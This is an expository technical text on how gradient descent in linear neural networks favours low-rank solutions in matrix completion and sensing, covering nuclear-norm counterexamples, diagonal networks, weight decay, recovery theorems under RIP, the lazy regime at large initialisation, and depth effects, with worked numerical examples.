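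Their strongest theorem covers the first column. It assumes that −G at zero has a unique largest eigenvalue, which is positive, and that training one column leads to a perfect fit. Under these assumptions, gradient flow on the full U ends at the same rank-one matrix in the limit as the initialization shrinks to zero. For later columns, the equivalence needs further assumptions, chiefly that the flow arrives near each intermediate matrix with some component along the next escape direction. They expect these assumptions to hold in general but do not prove it. They also ran gradient descent on a 20 by 20 target of rank three with 30% of its entries observed, using 20 random initializations at each initialization size. The runs followed the greedy algorithm's path more closely as the initialization became smaller.

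The theorem for the first column is enough to refute the formal conjecture. Li and colleagues use a symmetric 4 by 4 completion problem, whose top-right block is

```
[ 1   R ]
[ R   ? ]
```

with R greater than 1. The bottom-left block is the transpose, and both diagonal blocks are hidden. Apart from scale and position, the block above is Razin and Cohen's problem with c = 1/R. For R = 100, the fit with the smallest nuclear norm puts 1 in place of the question mark and has a nuclear norm of 400. Gradient flow puts 10,000 there, which gives a rank-one matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002. The result holds for every starting matrix that has some component along the leading eigenvector, so it does not depend on the sign of a determinant.

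Greedy low-rank learning and nuclear-norm minimisation reach the same solution whenever the greedy path ends at a fit that also has the smallest nuclear norm. This happens for the matrix of halves and for the much larger class of problems covered by the theorems on recovery from measurements with the restricted isometry property. They reach different solutions when the low-rank fit needs very large entries. Razin takes the failure of norms as a reason to study rank more widely, and proves a similar bias toward low rank for factorisations of tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices.

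Greedy low-rank learning is only a heuristic for minimising rank, because it adds a column whenever training stops at an imperfect fit, even if another matrix of the current rank would fit perfectly. Diagonal networks give a simple example of a similar failure.

### Diagonal networks and the ℓ1 norm

In a diagonal linear network, every layer is a diagonal matrix, and the final outputs are summed to give Σ_i β_i a_i for an input a. Each coefficient β_i is the product of d weights, one from each layer. A common version sets β_i = u_i^d − v_i^d, which allows coefficients of either sign, and starts all weights at α^(1/d), so that β starts at zero. The task is linear regression with fewer examples than coefficients.

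Diagonal matrices commute, so the proof of the nuclear-norm conjecture carries over almost unchanged. The nuclear norm of a diagonal matrix is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which for a vector of coefficients is the ℓ1 norm. At depth two, gradient flow ends at the perfect fit that minimises

Σ_i [ β_i arsinh(β_i / 2α) − √(β_i² + 4α²) ].

In this model, a norm does describe the bias. For small α, the inverse hyperbolic sine is close to log(|β_i|/α) in magnitude, so the sum is approximately log(1/α) times the ℓ1 norm, and training ends near the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. For large α, the expression is nearly quadratic, and training ends near the fit with the smallest sum of squares.

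Minimising the ℓ1 norm often gives a sparse solution, with few nonzero coefficients, but not always the sparsest. Suppose there are three coefficients and the data require β_1 = β_2 and 5β_1 + 5β_2 + β_3 = 10. The perfect fits are (t, t, 10 − 10t) for any number t. The sparsest is (0, 0, 10), with an ℓ1 norm of 10, whereas (1, 1, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 2. Gradient flow from a small start approaches (1, 1, 0), because the first two coefficients have larger gradients and fit the data before the third has grown. Minimising the number of nonzero singular values, which here correspond to nonzero coefficients, would wrongly predict (0, 0, 10).

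With a small but nonzero start, the third coefficient does not vanish completely. Solving the equations for its final size gives:

| Start α | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0037 | 0.0012 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000016 | 0.0000014 |

Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, determine how fast such errors shrink in general. Let g be the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, assumed unique. The distance between g and the end point of gradient flow is proportional to α for networks of depth three or more, and to α^(1−ρ) at depth two, where ρ depends on the data and lies between 0 and 1. Moving from g to another perfect fit can reduce the ℓ1 norm on the coefficients where g is nonzero, but it increases the norm by more on the others. The constant ρ is the largest possible ratio of the reduction to the increase. In the example, lowering t slightly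 reduces the norm by 2 units on the nonzero coefficients for every 10 it adds on the others, so ρ = 0.2 and the error at depth two shrinks as α^0.8.

Earlier work gave only upper bounds on the error for two-layer networks, and the best of these left the exponent unspecified. Matt and Stöger also prove a matching lower bound, so the slower rate is a property of two-layer networks and not of the proof. The slower rate matters most when ρ is close to 1, as it was in their experiments with noisy data. At ρ = 0.9, making the error ten times smaller requires an initialization ten billion times smaller.

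These results assume infinitely small steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the analysis to finite steps at any depth. Earlier results for networks with more than two layers required exponentially small steps or allowed exponentially large errors. The paper shows that gradient descent converges to the solution gradient flow would reach from a slightly different starting point, with the shift at most proportional to the largest step size.

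When all coefficients are positive, finite steps have the same effect as a smaller start. At depth two, a step of size η multiplies a weight by 1 − 2ηg, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the coefficient. With g held fixed, gradient flow would multiply the weight by e^(−2ηg), which is never smaller. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut show that the correction to the start has the same sign in deeper networks. They also prove convergence for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random subset of the data, and relate its limit to a weighted ℓ1 norm in which the altered start determines how much each coefficient counts.

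The success of the ℓ1 norm for diagonal networks is consistent with the counterexamples for full matrices, because a diagonal network can change only the sizes of its coefficients, while a full matrix can also rotate its singular vectors during training. In Razin and Cohen's problem, the measurements of the off-diagonal and diagonal entries do not commute, so no fixed set of eigenvectors reduces the problem to a diagonal one.

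### What weight decay minimises

Weight decay explicitly penalises large weights by adding λ Σ_j ‖W_j‖_F² to the loss, for a small positive λ, so that every step shrinks all weights by a fixed proportion. Which matrices W it favours depends on the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce each one.

The answer follows from balancedness. At the smallest sum of squares, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two adjacent layers cannot reduce the sum, and setting the derivative to zero gives exactly the balance relation. The layers therefore share the same nonzero singular values. Since W W^T is then the d-th power of W_d W_d^T, each layer's singular values are the d-th roots of those of W. Every layer contributes Σ_r σ_r^(2/d), and the minimum is

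Σ_j ‖W_j‖_F² = d Σ_r σ_r^(2/d).

The Schatten-p quasi-norm of W is the p-th root of Σ_r σ_r^p, so weight decay penalises the p-th power of this quasi-norm with p = 2/d. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, credit the identity to Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021).

At depth two, p equals 1 and the penalty is twice the nuclear norm. Weight decay thus minimises the norm that Gunasekar and co-authors had proposed gradient descent minimises without any penalty. In the 2 by 2 problem with c = 0.1, a two-layer network trained without weight decay from a small start approaches x = 10. With a little weight decay and enough training from a random start, it approaches a value near x = 0.1, because every local minimum of the penalised loss at depth two is global.

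At greater depths p is below 1, and the sum Σ_r σ_r^p slowly approaches the number of nonzero singular values as depth increases. In the same problem, the sum for the rank-one fit is 10.1 at depth two and 3.18 at depth four, while the sum for the best rank-two fit stays near 2. The rank-one fit has the lower penalty only from depth seven on, where the sums are 1.94 and 1.99 at depth seven. In this example, small initialisation favours low rank much more strongly than weight decay does.

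### One-way jumps under noisy training

For p below 1, the penalty is no longer convex, and the penalised loss can have local minima of several ranks. The zero matrix is always one of them. Wang and Jacot show that training can avoid minima whose rank is too low to fit the data if λ is small enough. There is no similar way to avoid minima whose rank is too high, and gradient descent can remain in one of them.

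Wang and Jacot then study stochastic gradient descent for matrix completion at depth three or more, with one randomly chosen observed entry per step. With weight decay of strength λ, the gradient from a single entry and the gradient of the penalty do not cancel at each step, so the weights keep moving even at a local minimum. For each rank r, they define a region of nearly balanced, bounded weights in which all but r singular values are close to zero. If λ and the step size η are small enough, training never leaves this region once it enters. From any starting point, training eventually enters the region with probability one. Noise can therefore move training from a higher rank to a lower one, but cannot move it back.

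Under the singular-value law, the data can make a small singular value σ grow at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/d), while weight decay shrinks it at a rate proportional to σ. At depth three or more, the exponent 2 − 2/d is above 1, so for small enough σ the decay is always stronger and the singular value cannot grow back. At depth two, both rates are proportional to σ, so a strong enough gradient can make a small singular value grow again.

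The drop to a lower rank relies on unlikely runs of samples. If every sampled entry over a long period comes from the same r columns, weight decay shrinks the other columns almost to zero because no samples counteract it there. Wang and Jacot's lower bound on the probability of such a run is (r/m)^T, where m is the smaller dimension of the matrix and T is of order 1/(λη), up to logarithmic factors. For a 2 by 2 matrix with r = 1 and T = 50, the bound is about one in 10^15. They acknowledge that the waiting time can be absurdly long.

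Jumps can happen much sooner in practice. Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network of width 100 on a 2 by 2 problem of the same type, where the matrix has rank one only if the hidden entry is 4. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, for which 1/(λη) is 50, the network jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Because such large values of λ and η prevent a close fit, the researchers also started separate runs from the network's weights at various times, using much smaller values. Only the runs that began after the jump recovered the correct hidden entry, while the earlier ones ended at rank two. In a harder version with a hidden entry of 10, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

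Wang and Jacot report that they had difficulty finding a problem where noise changes the outcome, because usually both methods succeed or both fail. Their proof also requires sampling with replacement, whereas practitioners usually go through a shuffled data set once before repeating any example, which rules out long runs of samples from a few columns. Finally, the jumps continue past the correct rank. If the target has rank three, training with fixed λ and η eventually falls to rank one or lower, so one has to reduce both values after the rank has dropped far enough but before it drops too far.

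## When gradient descent recovers the matrix

A low-rank fit is useful only if it matches the target matrix and training reaches it from an ordinary random start. For two-layer networks, several theorems guarantee both, under conditions on the measurements, the target and the size of the starting weights. In a wide network, starting weights of the usual size violate the last condition, and the network fits the same data perfectly but learns nothing about the unseen directions.

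### From low rank to a small test error

Suppose W* has rank r, the measurements satisfy RIP of order 2r, and training ends at a matrix W of rank at most r. The difference W − W* then has rank at most 2r, so the definition of RIP gives

‖W − W*‖_F² ≤ (1/(1 − δ)) Σ_i ⟨A_i, W − W*⟩².

The sum on the right is n times the training loss. For matrices of rank at most r, a small training loss therefore implies a small error in every direction, including the unseen ones.

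A trained network never has rank exactly r, so W is a rank-r matrix plus a remainder R. This remainder can cancel the effect of an error on the measurements. Splitting R into rank-one pieces and applying RIP to each shows that R changes the list of measurements by at most √(1 + δ) times its nuclear norm. For example, a hundred leftover singular values of 0.001 give R a nuclear norm of 0.1. A proof of recovery has to show that this norm stays small until the network fits the data.

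To do so, the proofs compare training with the case of full observation. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, its gradient with respect to W is

G = Σ_i ⟨A_i, W − W*⟩ A_i,

whereas full observation would give W − W*. Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, use RIP to show that Σ_i ⟨A_i, Q⟩ A_i behaves like Q whenever Q has approximately low rank. As long as W has low rank, G is then close to the gradient under full observation, and a step along that gradient leaves W with approximately low rank. The argument can be repeated at the next step.

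How close the two gradients are depends on the norm. Take a 100 by 100 target of rank one and Frobenius norm 1, with 2,000 suitably scaled Gaussian measurements. At W = 0 the negative gradient is W* plus an error whose entries are typically about 0.022. The error's Frobenius norm is about 2.2, more than twice the target's. But its largest singular value is only about 0.45, less than half the target's, because the error is spread over all 100 directions and the target lies in one.

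Gradient descent on a single weight matrix cannot use this difference. Starting from zero, it converges to the projection of W* onto the span of the measurements, which here leaves out about 80% of the target's squared norm. In a two-layer network, each direction grows exponentially at its own rate, so by the time the target's direction has grown 1,000-fold in each layer, the strongest error direction has grown only about 20-fold. Li, Ma and Zhang call this a denoising effect of the factorisation. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised less well on a single matrix than on the factors, even when they forced the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues.

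Their theorem requires RIP of order 4r and covers symmetric targets without negative eigenvalues. The model is W = U U^T, where U is a square matrix that starts at α times any orthogonal matrix. The squared Frobenius error is then at most a constant times α√m for an m by m target and does not depend on the number of weights. The bound holds throughout a window of training steps. For m = 100, α = 10^−10 and equal nonzero singular values, the window runs from about 28/η to 10,000/η steps, up to constants, so the stopping time does not need to be chosen carefully.

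Under these conditions W* is also the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, so the theorem settles the nuclear-norm conjecture for measurements with RIP. The proof is very different from the one for commuting measurements, where the measurement matrices alone fix the eigenvectors of W in advance. Random measurements don't seem to fix the eigenvectors this way, and Li, Ma and Zhang instead show that the approximate rank of W stays no higher than fitting the data requires.

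### Alignment, growth and convergence

The orthogonal start makes the proof easier but is unusual in practice. In *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021) start from Gaussian weights and let U have any number of columns k ≥ r. Each step replaces U with U − ηGU. Their analysis divides training into three phases.

At first U U^T is negligible, so G stays close to −M, where M = Σ_i y_i A_i. After t steps, U is approximately (I + ηM)^t U_0. Repeated multiplication by a fixed matrix is the power method, a standard way to compute leading eigenvectors. As in greedy low-rank learning, the parts of U along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues grow faster. RIP ensures that M has r large eigenvalues and that the others are much smaller. Older recovery algorithms compute the leading eigenvectors of M explicitly to choose a good starting point, which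 is called spectral initialisation. Gradient descent from a small random start does the same without a separate step. By the end of this phase, the columns of U point roughly in the right directions, but W is still so small that the test error has hardly changed.

For the second phase, split U into a signal of rank r and a remainder whose columns are orthogonal to the column space of W*. Let σ_1 and σ_r be the largest and smallest nonzero singular values of W*, and let s be the smallest singular value of the part of U inside that column space. Each step multiplies s by at least

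1 + η(σ_r/4 − s²),

so s grows exponentially while it is small. The remainder grows by a factor of at most 1 + η(9θσ_1 + 2e), where θ measures the angle between the signal's column space and that of W*, and e is the error in G due to incomplete measurement. For the signal to outgrow the remainder, θσ_1 must be much smaller than σ_r. The first phase therefore has to bring θ below a small constant times σ_r/σ_1. During the second phase, θ contracts at every step except for terms due to measurement error and finite step size, so the two column spaces stay close.

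This alignment also keeps training away from stationary points of rank below r, where the gradient is zero. Earlier work had shown that, under RIP, the loss decreases in some direction from each of these points, but gradient descent can still take exponentially long to leave one. The theorem gives a polynomial bound on the number of steps, even when U has only r columns.

Once s² reaches σ_r/10, the third phase begins, and the error inside the column space shrinks by a constant factor per step. The error that is left comes from the remainder and depends on the starting size α. The final Frobenius error is at most proportional to α^(21/16), and the number of steps grows only with log(1/α), so a smaller start improves accuracy with few extra steps.

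As the loss falls in this last phase, the column space of U turns slightly from the leading eigenvectors of M, which are only estimates, to those of W*. In the matrix of halves, the leading eigenvector of W turns in the same way, although that example lacks RIP and the theorem doesn't cover it.

Extra width appreciably shortens only the first phase. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi bound the lengths of the three phases by logarithms, in units of 1/(ησ_r). Their experiments use a 200 by 200 target of rank five with equal nonzero singular values, 10,000 Gaussian measurements and α = 1/2,800,000. With these settings, the first logarithm falls from about 2.2 with ten columns to 0.7 with 200, while the other two stay at about 14.8. A wide random matrix is more likely to have a sizeable component along every direction needed to represent the target, so alignment takes less time. In the experiments, increasing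 the number of columns from five to ten reduced the steps needed to reach a given test error, and adding more columns, up to 30, made little difference.

### Two separate layers

A linear network of depth two has two different layers, and its product W_2 W_1 can be rectangular or have negative eigenvalues. Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie (2023) prove in *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* that gradient descent recovers the matrix in this setting. Alexander and colleagues restate the result and say it is the only one available to them that guarantees a low generalisation loss with high probability for gradient descent with finite steps and a conventional random start.

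Let κ = σ_1/σ_r be the condition number of W*. The theorem assumes:

- The target has rank r, the network has depth two and hidden width k ≥ r, and the data contain no noise.
- The measurements satisfy RIP of order 2r + 1 with a constant δ of at most c/(κ³√r).
- All starting weights are independent Gaussians with standard deviation α, below a limit that depends on k, κ and the size of the matrix.
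- The step size is below a limit that shrinks as κ^−5 and, slowly, as α decreases.

After a number of steps proportional to log(1/α)/(ησ_r), the largest singular value of W − W* is at most a constant times α^(3/5), for a fixed target. The probability of failure falls exponentially with the width.

The order 2r + 1 comes from comparing G with W − W*. The difference between a rank-r signal and W* has rank up to 2r. The proof bounds the largest singular value of the gradient error by taking the error's inner product with a rank-one matrix, which adds one to the order. This also multiplies δ by roughly √r, so δ has to shrink as 1/√r. Gaussian measurements achieve a given δ once their number exceeds a constant times r(m + m′)/δ², so the theorem needs about κ^6 r²(m + m′) of them. Nuclear-norm minimisation needs a number proportional to r, not r². Stöger and Soltanolkotabi call the correct dependence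 on rank a major open problem for non-convex methods and cite numerical evidence that it is linear here too.

In experiments that support the same conclusion, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues recover 100 by 50 matrices of rank five from 2,000 Gaussian measurements. Such a matrix has 725 degrees of freedom, while r²(m + m′) is 3,750 before multiplying by κ^6 and the unspecified constant. The number of measurements the theorem requires does not depend on the hidden width k, so extra weights do not increase it.

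The restriction on the initialization is much more severe. For large k, the limit on α is proportional to k^−7. Alexander and colleagues restate this using Kaiming scaling, where each layer's weights have variance ν divided by the layer's input size. The limit then becomes ν = O(k^(−27/2)). At k = 100 this is 10^−27, up to constants, whereas common practice keeps ν near 1 at any width. The exponent needs some caution because the original theorem gives both layers the same standard deviation, while Kaiming scaling makes the first layer's larger by a factor of √(k/m′). The restated exponents correspond to taking α as the geometric mean of the two standard deviations.

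Nothing suggests that training needs such tiny weights. Alexander and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks on rank-one targets, and gradient descent from a small initialisation generalised well at every width they tried. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues find that the test error falls as a power of α, with no sharp threshold.

The condition number has a large effect on the permitted start. In the symmetric theorem, the limit on α contains the factor

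(2κ √(m/min{k, m}))^(−6κ).

For a square U and equal nonzero singular values, this is 2^−6, or about 0.016. If the largest singular value is four times the smallest, it is 8^−24, or about 2 × 10^−22. The power method explains why the condition number κ appears in the exponent. When the weakest target direction has grown by a factor of g, the strongest has grown by about g^κ, and the gradient is approximately constant only while the strongest is still small. The limit for two separate layers also contains a power proportional to κ. These theorems are therefore of little use for a target whose smallest nonzero singular value is tiny, even if its rank is low.

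A larger width k reduces the risk of a bad starting point. Along the r directions of the target, the smallest singular value of a Gaussian starting matrix is typically at least about α(√k − √(r − 1)). For r = 5, this is 0.24α at k = 5 and 8α at k = 100. When k = r, the starting matrix can easily have almost no component along one of the required directions, and training then takes longer to learn it.

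The two layers also have to stay approximately balanced. Gradient flow preserves the difference W_2^T W_2 − W_1 W_1^T exactly, but a finite step changes it by

η²(W_1 G^T G W_1^T − W_2^T G G^T W_2).

Under full observation, the two terms cancel if the layers are balanced and W has the same singular vectors as W*. Under partial observation, the measurement error in G prevents the cancellation. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues observed this difference in the imbalance, which stayed almost constant with full observation but, with 2,000 measurements, rose while the signal was growing and then levelled off. When the initial weights were small, the final level did not depend on α. It was proportional to the step size η, as expected if each step adds an amount of order η² and training takes on the order of 1/η steps. A bound on the overall imbalance was not enough for their proof, so they also showed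 that the imbalance is much smaller in the directions that carry no signal.

### Wide networks at the standard scale

What happens if ν stays at 1 while the network becomes wider? The answer follows from a short calculation, which is a heuristic derivation from the gradient equations and not a theorem from the papers above. For two layers under gradient flow,

dW/dt = −(W_2 W_2^T G + G W_1^T W_1),

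whether or not the layers are balanced. The entries of W_1 have variance ν/m′ and those of W_2 have variance ν/k. Each entry of W_2 W_2^T and W_1^T W_1 is a sum of k products, so by the law of large numbers both matrices approach multiples of the identity as k grows:

W_2 W_2^T ≈ ν I and W_1^T W_1 ≈ (νk/m′) I.

At the start, then, W moves along its own gradient:

dW/dt ≈ −ν(1 + k/m′) G.

The multiplier does not depend on the singular values of W, so the mechanism that makes strong directions grow faster is gone.

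The approximation remains valid for the rest of training because the weights change very little. Fitting the data requires a change in W whose size does not grow with k. Since W_1^T W_1 is of order k, a change in W_2 of order 1/√k is enough, while W_2 has a Frobenius norm of about √(mν) at any width. The change in W_1 is smaller still. The relative changes vanish as k grows, so the two products above remain close to multiples of the identity.

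The gradient G is always a combination of the measurement matrices A_i, so W can move only within their span. Its components along the unseen directions keep the random values they had before training. For a matrix A of unit length, the starting value of ⟨A, W⟩ has mean zero and variance ν²/m′, which gives an expected generalisation loss of

ν²/m′ + L_gen(0),

where L_gen(0) is the loss of the zero matrix. For 5 by 5 targets of norm 1 with 15 Gaussian measurements, L_gen(0) is typically about 0.04. At ν = 1 the trained network's expected loss is about 0.24, six times as high. A network drawn at random and never trained has the same expected loss.

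In the matrix of halves, the hidden entry likewise stays at its random starting value. Starting W at exactly zero would remove the random part of the error, but the hidden entry would then stay at zero, as with a single weight matrix. So wide networks at this scale lose all bias toward low rank.

This behaviour is called the lazy regime. The standard theory for it uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes a network through its linearisation at the starting weights. According to Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, the theory implies that if the starting weights are large enough and there are more weights than measurements, gradient descent reaches zero training loss at an exponential rate, but the weights stay close to where they began and W does not approach W*. This agrees with the calculation and with the diagonal networks, in which a large α replaces the ℓ1 norm with something close to the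 sum of squares.

Experiments show the effect at moderate width. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues trained networks of width 40 on 100 by 50 targets of rank five. With a very large initialization, the training error fell to zero exponentially while the test error stayed high and roughly constant. With a small initialization, both errors fell. In the symmetric case, with 180 columns, Stöger and Soltanolkotabi found that at an initialization scale of α = 0.5 the training error fell to machine precision but the test error barely changed. At α = 0.001, both errors dropped quickly at first, and then only the training error continued towards zero. The theorem bounds the error at a particular step and does not describe this later part of training.

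Whether training is lazy depends on the size of the initial weights as well as the width. A rough criterion compares the layers' initial multiplier, ν(1 + k/m′), with the multiplier that balanced layers would have after learning the target, which is at most 2σ_1. If the initial multiplier is much larger, learning hardly changes it and training is lazy. For m′ = 5, σ_1 = 1 and ν = 1, the initial multiplier equals 2σ_1 at k = 5 and is about 50 times larger at k = 500. To leave the lazy regime, ν must fall faster than 1/k as the network widens. A clear preference for low rank requires even smaller initial weights, because the remainder has to stay negligible until the network fits the data.

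Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check does no better than chance on the unseen directions in very wide networks. When they compare it with gradient descent at different widths, they start gradient descent from small weights but draw random samples from a Kaiming prior, which gives larger weights. If gradient descent started at that larger scale, it would also do no better than chance on the unseen directions in a sufficiently wide network. The advantage of gradient descent in wide networks therefore comes from combining it with small initial weights.

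### Targets that are not low rank

No training method can learn a component that the data do not constrain. If the hidden entry of the matrix of halves were −1/2, the preference for low rank would increase the generalisation loss. A two-layer network initialised with small weights would still predict about 1/2 for that entry, giving a loss of about 1, while a single weight matrix initialised at zero would have a loss of 0.25.

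Many matrices in applications lie between these cases, with a few large singular values and a tail of small ones. In matrix sensing, the tail adds a small amount to every measurement and so acts like noise. Li, Ma and Zhang state that their analysis still holds with a little Gaussian noise in the measurements, and Soltanolkotabi and colleagues cite an extension of the symmetric theorem to noisy data. Zero training loss is then no longer the goal, because generally no matrix of rank r fits such data exactly, and training to a perfect fit has to add directions beyond the first r.

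Chou and colleagues showed that, under full observation, W passes through stages at which its effective rank matches that of the target's best rank-one approximation, then its best rank-two approximation, and so on. In *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, Wang and Chou (2026) ask whether these stages still occur when training on the target plus a symmetric noise matrix E. As in the earlier work, all layers start at α times the identity, and the noiseless target has no negative eigenvalues.

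The stages provably persist under noise. During the stage for rank L, the effective rank of W differs from that of the noiseless rank-L approximation by at most 2L‖E‖/σ_1, plus a term that is small when α is small. Here ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the noise. For L = 2, σ_1 = 10 and ‖E‖ = 0.1, the noise contributes at most 0.04. A second bound, on the matrix itself, is weaker when eigenvalues are close together, because noise then rotates the eigenvectors more easily. With eigenvalues of 10 and 5, the rank-one part of W differs from the noiseless one by at most about 12‖E‖ in Frobenius norm, again plus a small term.

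Gaussian noise affects these bounds less than its total size suggests. In a 200 by 200 matrix with noise of standard deviation 0.01 in every entry, E has a Frobenius norm of 2 but a largest singular value of only about 0.28. The noise, like the error from incomplete measurement, spreads over many directions, each of which grows slowly.

The next eigenvalue of the noisy target determines when each stage ends. For two layers, the guaranteed period for rank L ends at a step roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), where λ is the (L + 1)th eigenvalue. If the true target has rank L, then λ comes entirely from noise, and halving the noise about doubles the time before the noise appears in W. If the target's spectrum decays slowly, there is no such delay, because each eigenvalue is never much smaller than the one before it.

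The formulas for these windows are conservative. Wang and Chou illustrate them with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, α = 0.01 and a step size of 0.005, and report clearly visible plateaus at ranks one, two and three. With these values and the paper's error tolerances of 0.05 and 0.1, the formulas give a rank-two window from about step 583 to step 701. The rank-one window would start at step 416 and end at step 172, so it is empty, and the theorem does not establish the rank-one plateau at these settings.

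The bound on how far noise shifts a window assumes that eigenvalue L + 1 of the noiseless target is larger than ‖E‖, which excludes a target of exact rank L. Their theorem that W converges to the noiseless target also cannot hold in general, because the loss compares W with the noisy matrix, their error bound keeps a term proportional to ‖E‖, and their equation for the eigenvalues leads to the noisy values with any negative ones set to zero. Recovery from noisy data therefore depends on stopping during the right stage, whereas the theorems for exact low-rank targets allow training to continue for a long time without harm.

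## What depth changes under gradient descent

The recovery theorems for random starts and partial data cover two-layer networks. For deeper networks, the evidence comes from experiments and from small problems with exact solutions. In both, the bias toward low rank grows with depth. A stronger bias helps if the target has low rank and there is enough data to identify it, but can do harm otherwise.

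### Completing a matrix from few entries

Arora and colleagues built random 100 by 100 target matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, revealed a random set of entries, and trained networks of depth two, three and four to fit those entries. Every hidden layer had width 100. The step size and the standard deviation of the starting weights were both 0.001, and training stopped when the loss fell below 10^−6 or after a million steps. They increased the number of revealed entries in steps of 250 and measured the error between the learned matrix W and the target W* as ‖W − W*‖_F / ‖W*‖_F. With few entries, the networks of depth three and four had much lower errors than the network of depth two. With more entries, all three recovered the target. Gaussian measurements gave the same pattern.

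The comparison gives the deeper networks the advantage of a smaller starting W. Every weight has the same standard deviation, so the entries of W start at about 10^−5 at depth two, 10^−7 at depth three and 10^−9 at depth four. Arora and colleagues also tried smaller starting weights, down to a quarter of the original size, which lowered the rank that the two-layer network reached but had no visible effect at depth three. However, quartering the weights makes the two-layer product only 16 times smaller, and it would have to be 100 times smaller to match the original three-layer product, so these runs do not separate the effect of depth from that of starting size.

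Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, scaled the starting weights so that W had the same typical size at every depth. These are their mean squared errors for 100 by 100 targets of rank 5, with training from a random start:

| Depth | 1,500 entries revealed | 2,000 entries revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.053 |
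| 3 | 0.118 | 0.0001 |

The depth-one errors are close to 0.85 and 0.80, the fractions of entries that are hidden, as expected for a model that never changes a hidden entry. Depth three still does far better than depth two, so starting size cannot fully explain the advantage.

### Two observed entries on a diagonal

*Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion* (Shin and Yun, 2026) traces part of the difference to whether the observed entries share weights. Its smallest example is a 2 by 2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and the off-diagonal entries hidden. A perfect fit has rank one if the hidden entries multiply to 1. In 2024, Govind Menon listed it as an open problem to prove that deep networks reach a low-rank fit for this matrix.

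With two layers, the top-left entry of W is the first row of W_2 times the first column of W_1, and the bottom-right entry is the second row times the second column. The two entries have no weights in common, so training splits into two independent problems. In each problem, the row and the column grow towards a shared direction that depends on their random starting values. Training does not align the two directions, and smaller starting weights change only the lengths of the vectors. In a wide network, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the hidden entries end up near zero and W has rank two.

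With three layers, each observed entry is a row of W_3 times the whole of W_2 times a column of W_1. Both entries now depend on every weight in W_2. Shin and Yun call the dynamics decoupled if the observed entries can be divided into groups such that the gradients of any two entries from different groups, taken with respect to all weights, stay perpendicular throughout training. Otherwise the dynamics are coupled. For the two diagonal entries, the inner product of the gradients is always zero at depth two, but at depth three it is

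(W_3 W_3^T)_12 · (W_1^T W_1)_12.

The coupling vanishes if every layer is a multiple of the identity. If the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, the dynamics at depth three or more are coupled with probability one, regardless of which entries are observed.

For a symmetric start the example can be solved by hand. Let W start with equal diagonal entries and equal, positive off-diagonal entries, and let each layer be the d-th root of W, so that the layers are balanced. The singular vectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1) throughout training. The diagonal entries of W are (σ_1 + σ_2)/2 and the hidden ones are (σ_1 − σ_2)/2. Since G is a multiple of the identity, it has the same component along both directions, and the singular-value law gives

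dσ_1 / σ_1^(2−2/d) = dσ_2 / σ_2^(2−2/d).

At depth two, the ratio σ_1/σ_2 therefore never changes. At depth three or more, the constant quantity is

σ_2^−(1−2/d) − σ_1^−(1−2/d).

Training ends when σ_1 + σ_2 = 2. The table shows the results when W starts with singular values of 0.00121 and 0.00081 at every depth. The last two columns give the generalisation loss when the target is the matrix of ones and when it is the identity, both of which agree with the data.

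| Depth | Final σ_2 | Hidden entries | L_gen, target all ones | L_gen, target identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Limit of large depth | 0.0024 | 0.998 | 0.000006 | 0.995 |

If W starts a thousand times smaller, the final σ_2 is still 0.80 at depth two but falls to 0.00035 at depth three and 0.000024 at depth four.

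The nuclear norm doesn't explain this difference, because every completion without negative eigenvalues has the smallest possible nuclear norm, 2, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Arora and colleagues extend the nuclear-norm proof for commuting measurements to every depth, for layers that start at a multiple of the identity. Their theorem applies here, but it doesn't distinguish between the identity and the matrix of ones, since both have the minimum nuclear norm.

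### Conditions for reaching rank one

Shin and Yun's theorem covers larger matrices whose observed entries form n square blocks of size s along the diagonal, all with the same positive value w*. Every layer starts with α on the diagonal and τα elsewhere, where τ is at least 0 and below 1. Gradient flow always reaches zero loss, with at most n nonzero singular values: one leading value σ_1 and n − 1 equal smaller ones. They add up to n s w*, and the outcome depends on depth and on τ:

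- At depth two, the dynamics are decoupled for every τ. The ratio of σ_1 to the others is ((1 + (ns − 1)τ)/(1 − τ))², whatever the value of α.
- At depth three or more with τ = 0, the dynamics are also decoupled, and all n singular values equal s w*.
- At depth three or more with τ above 0, the dynamics are coupled. As α shrinks to zero, the smaller singular values vanish relative to σ_1, so W approaches rank one.

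When the observed entries of a 10 by 10 matrix are the ten ones on its diagonal and τ = 0.01, the singular values at depth two are one of 1.19 and nine of 0.98. At depth three with α = 0.01, they are one of 9.99 and nine of 0.0011.

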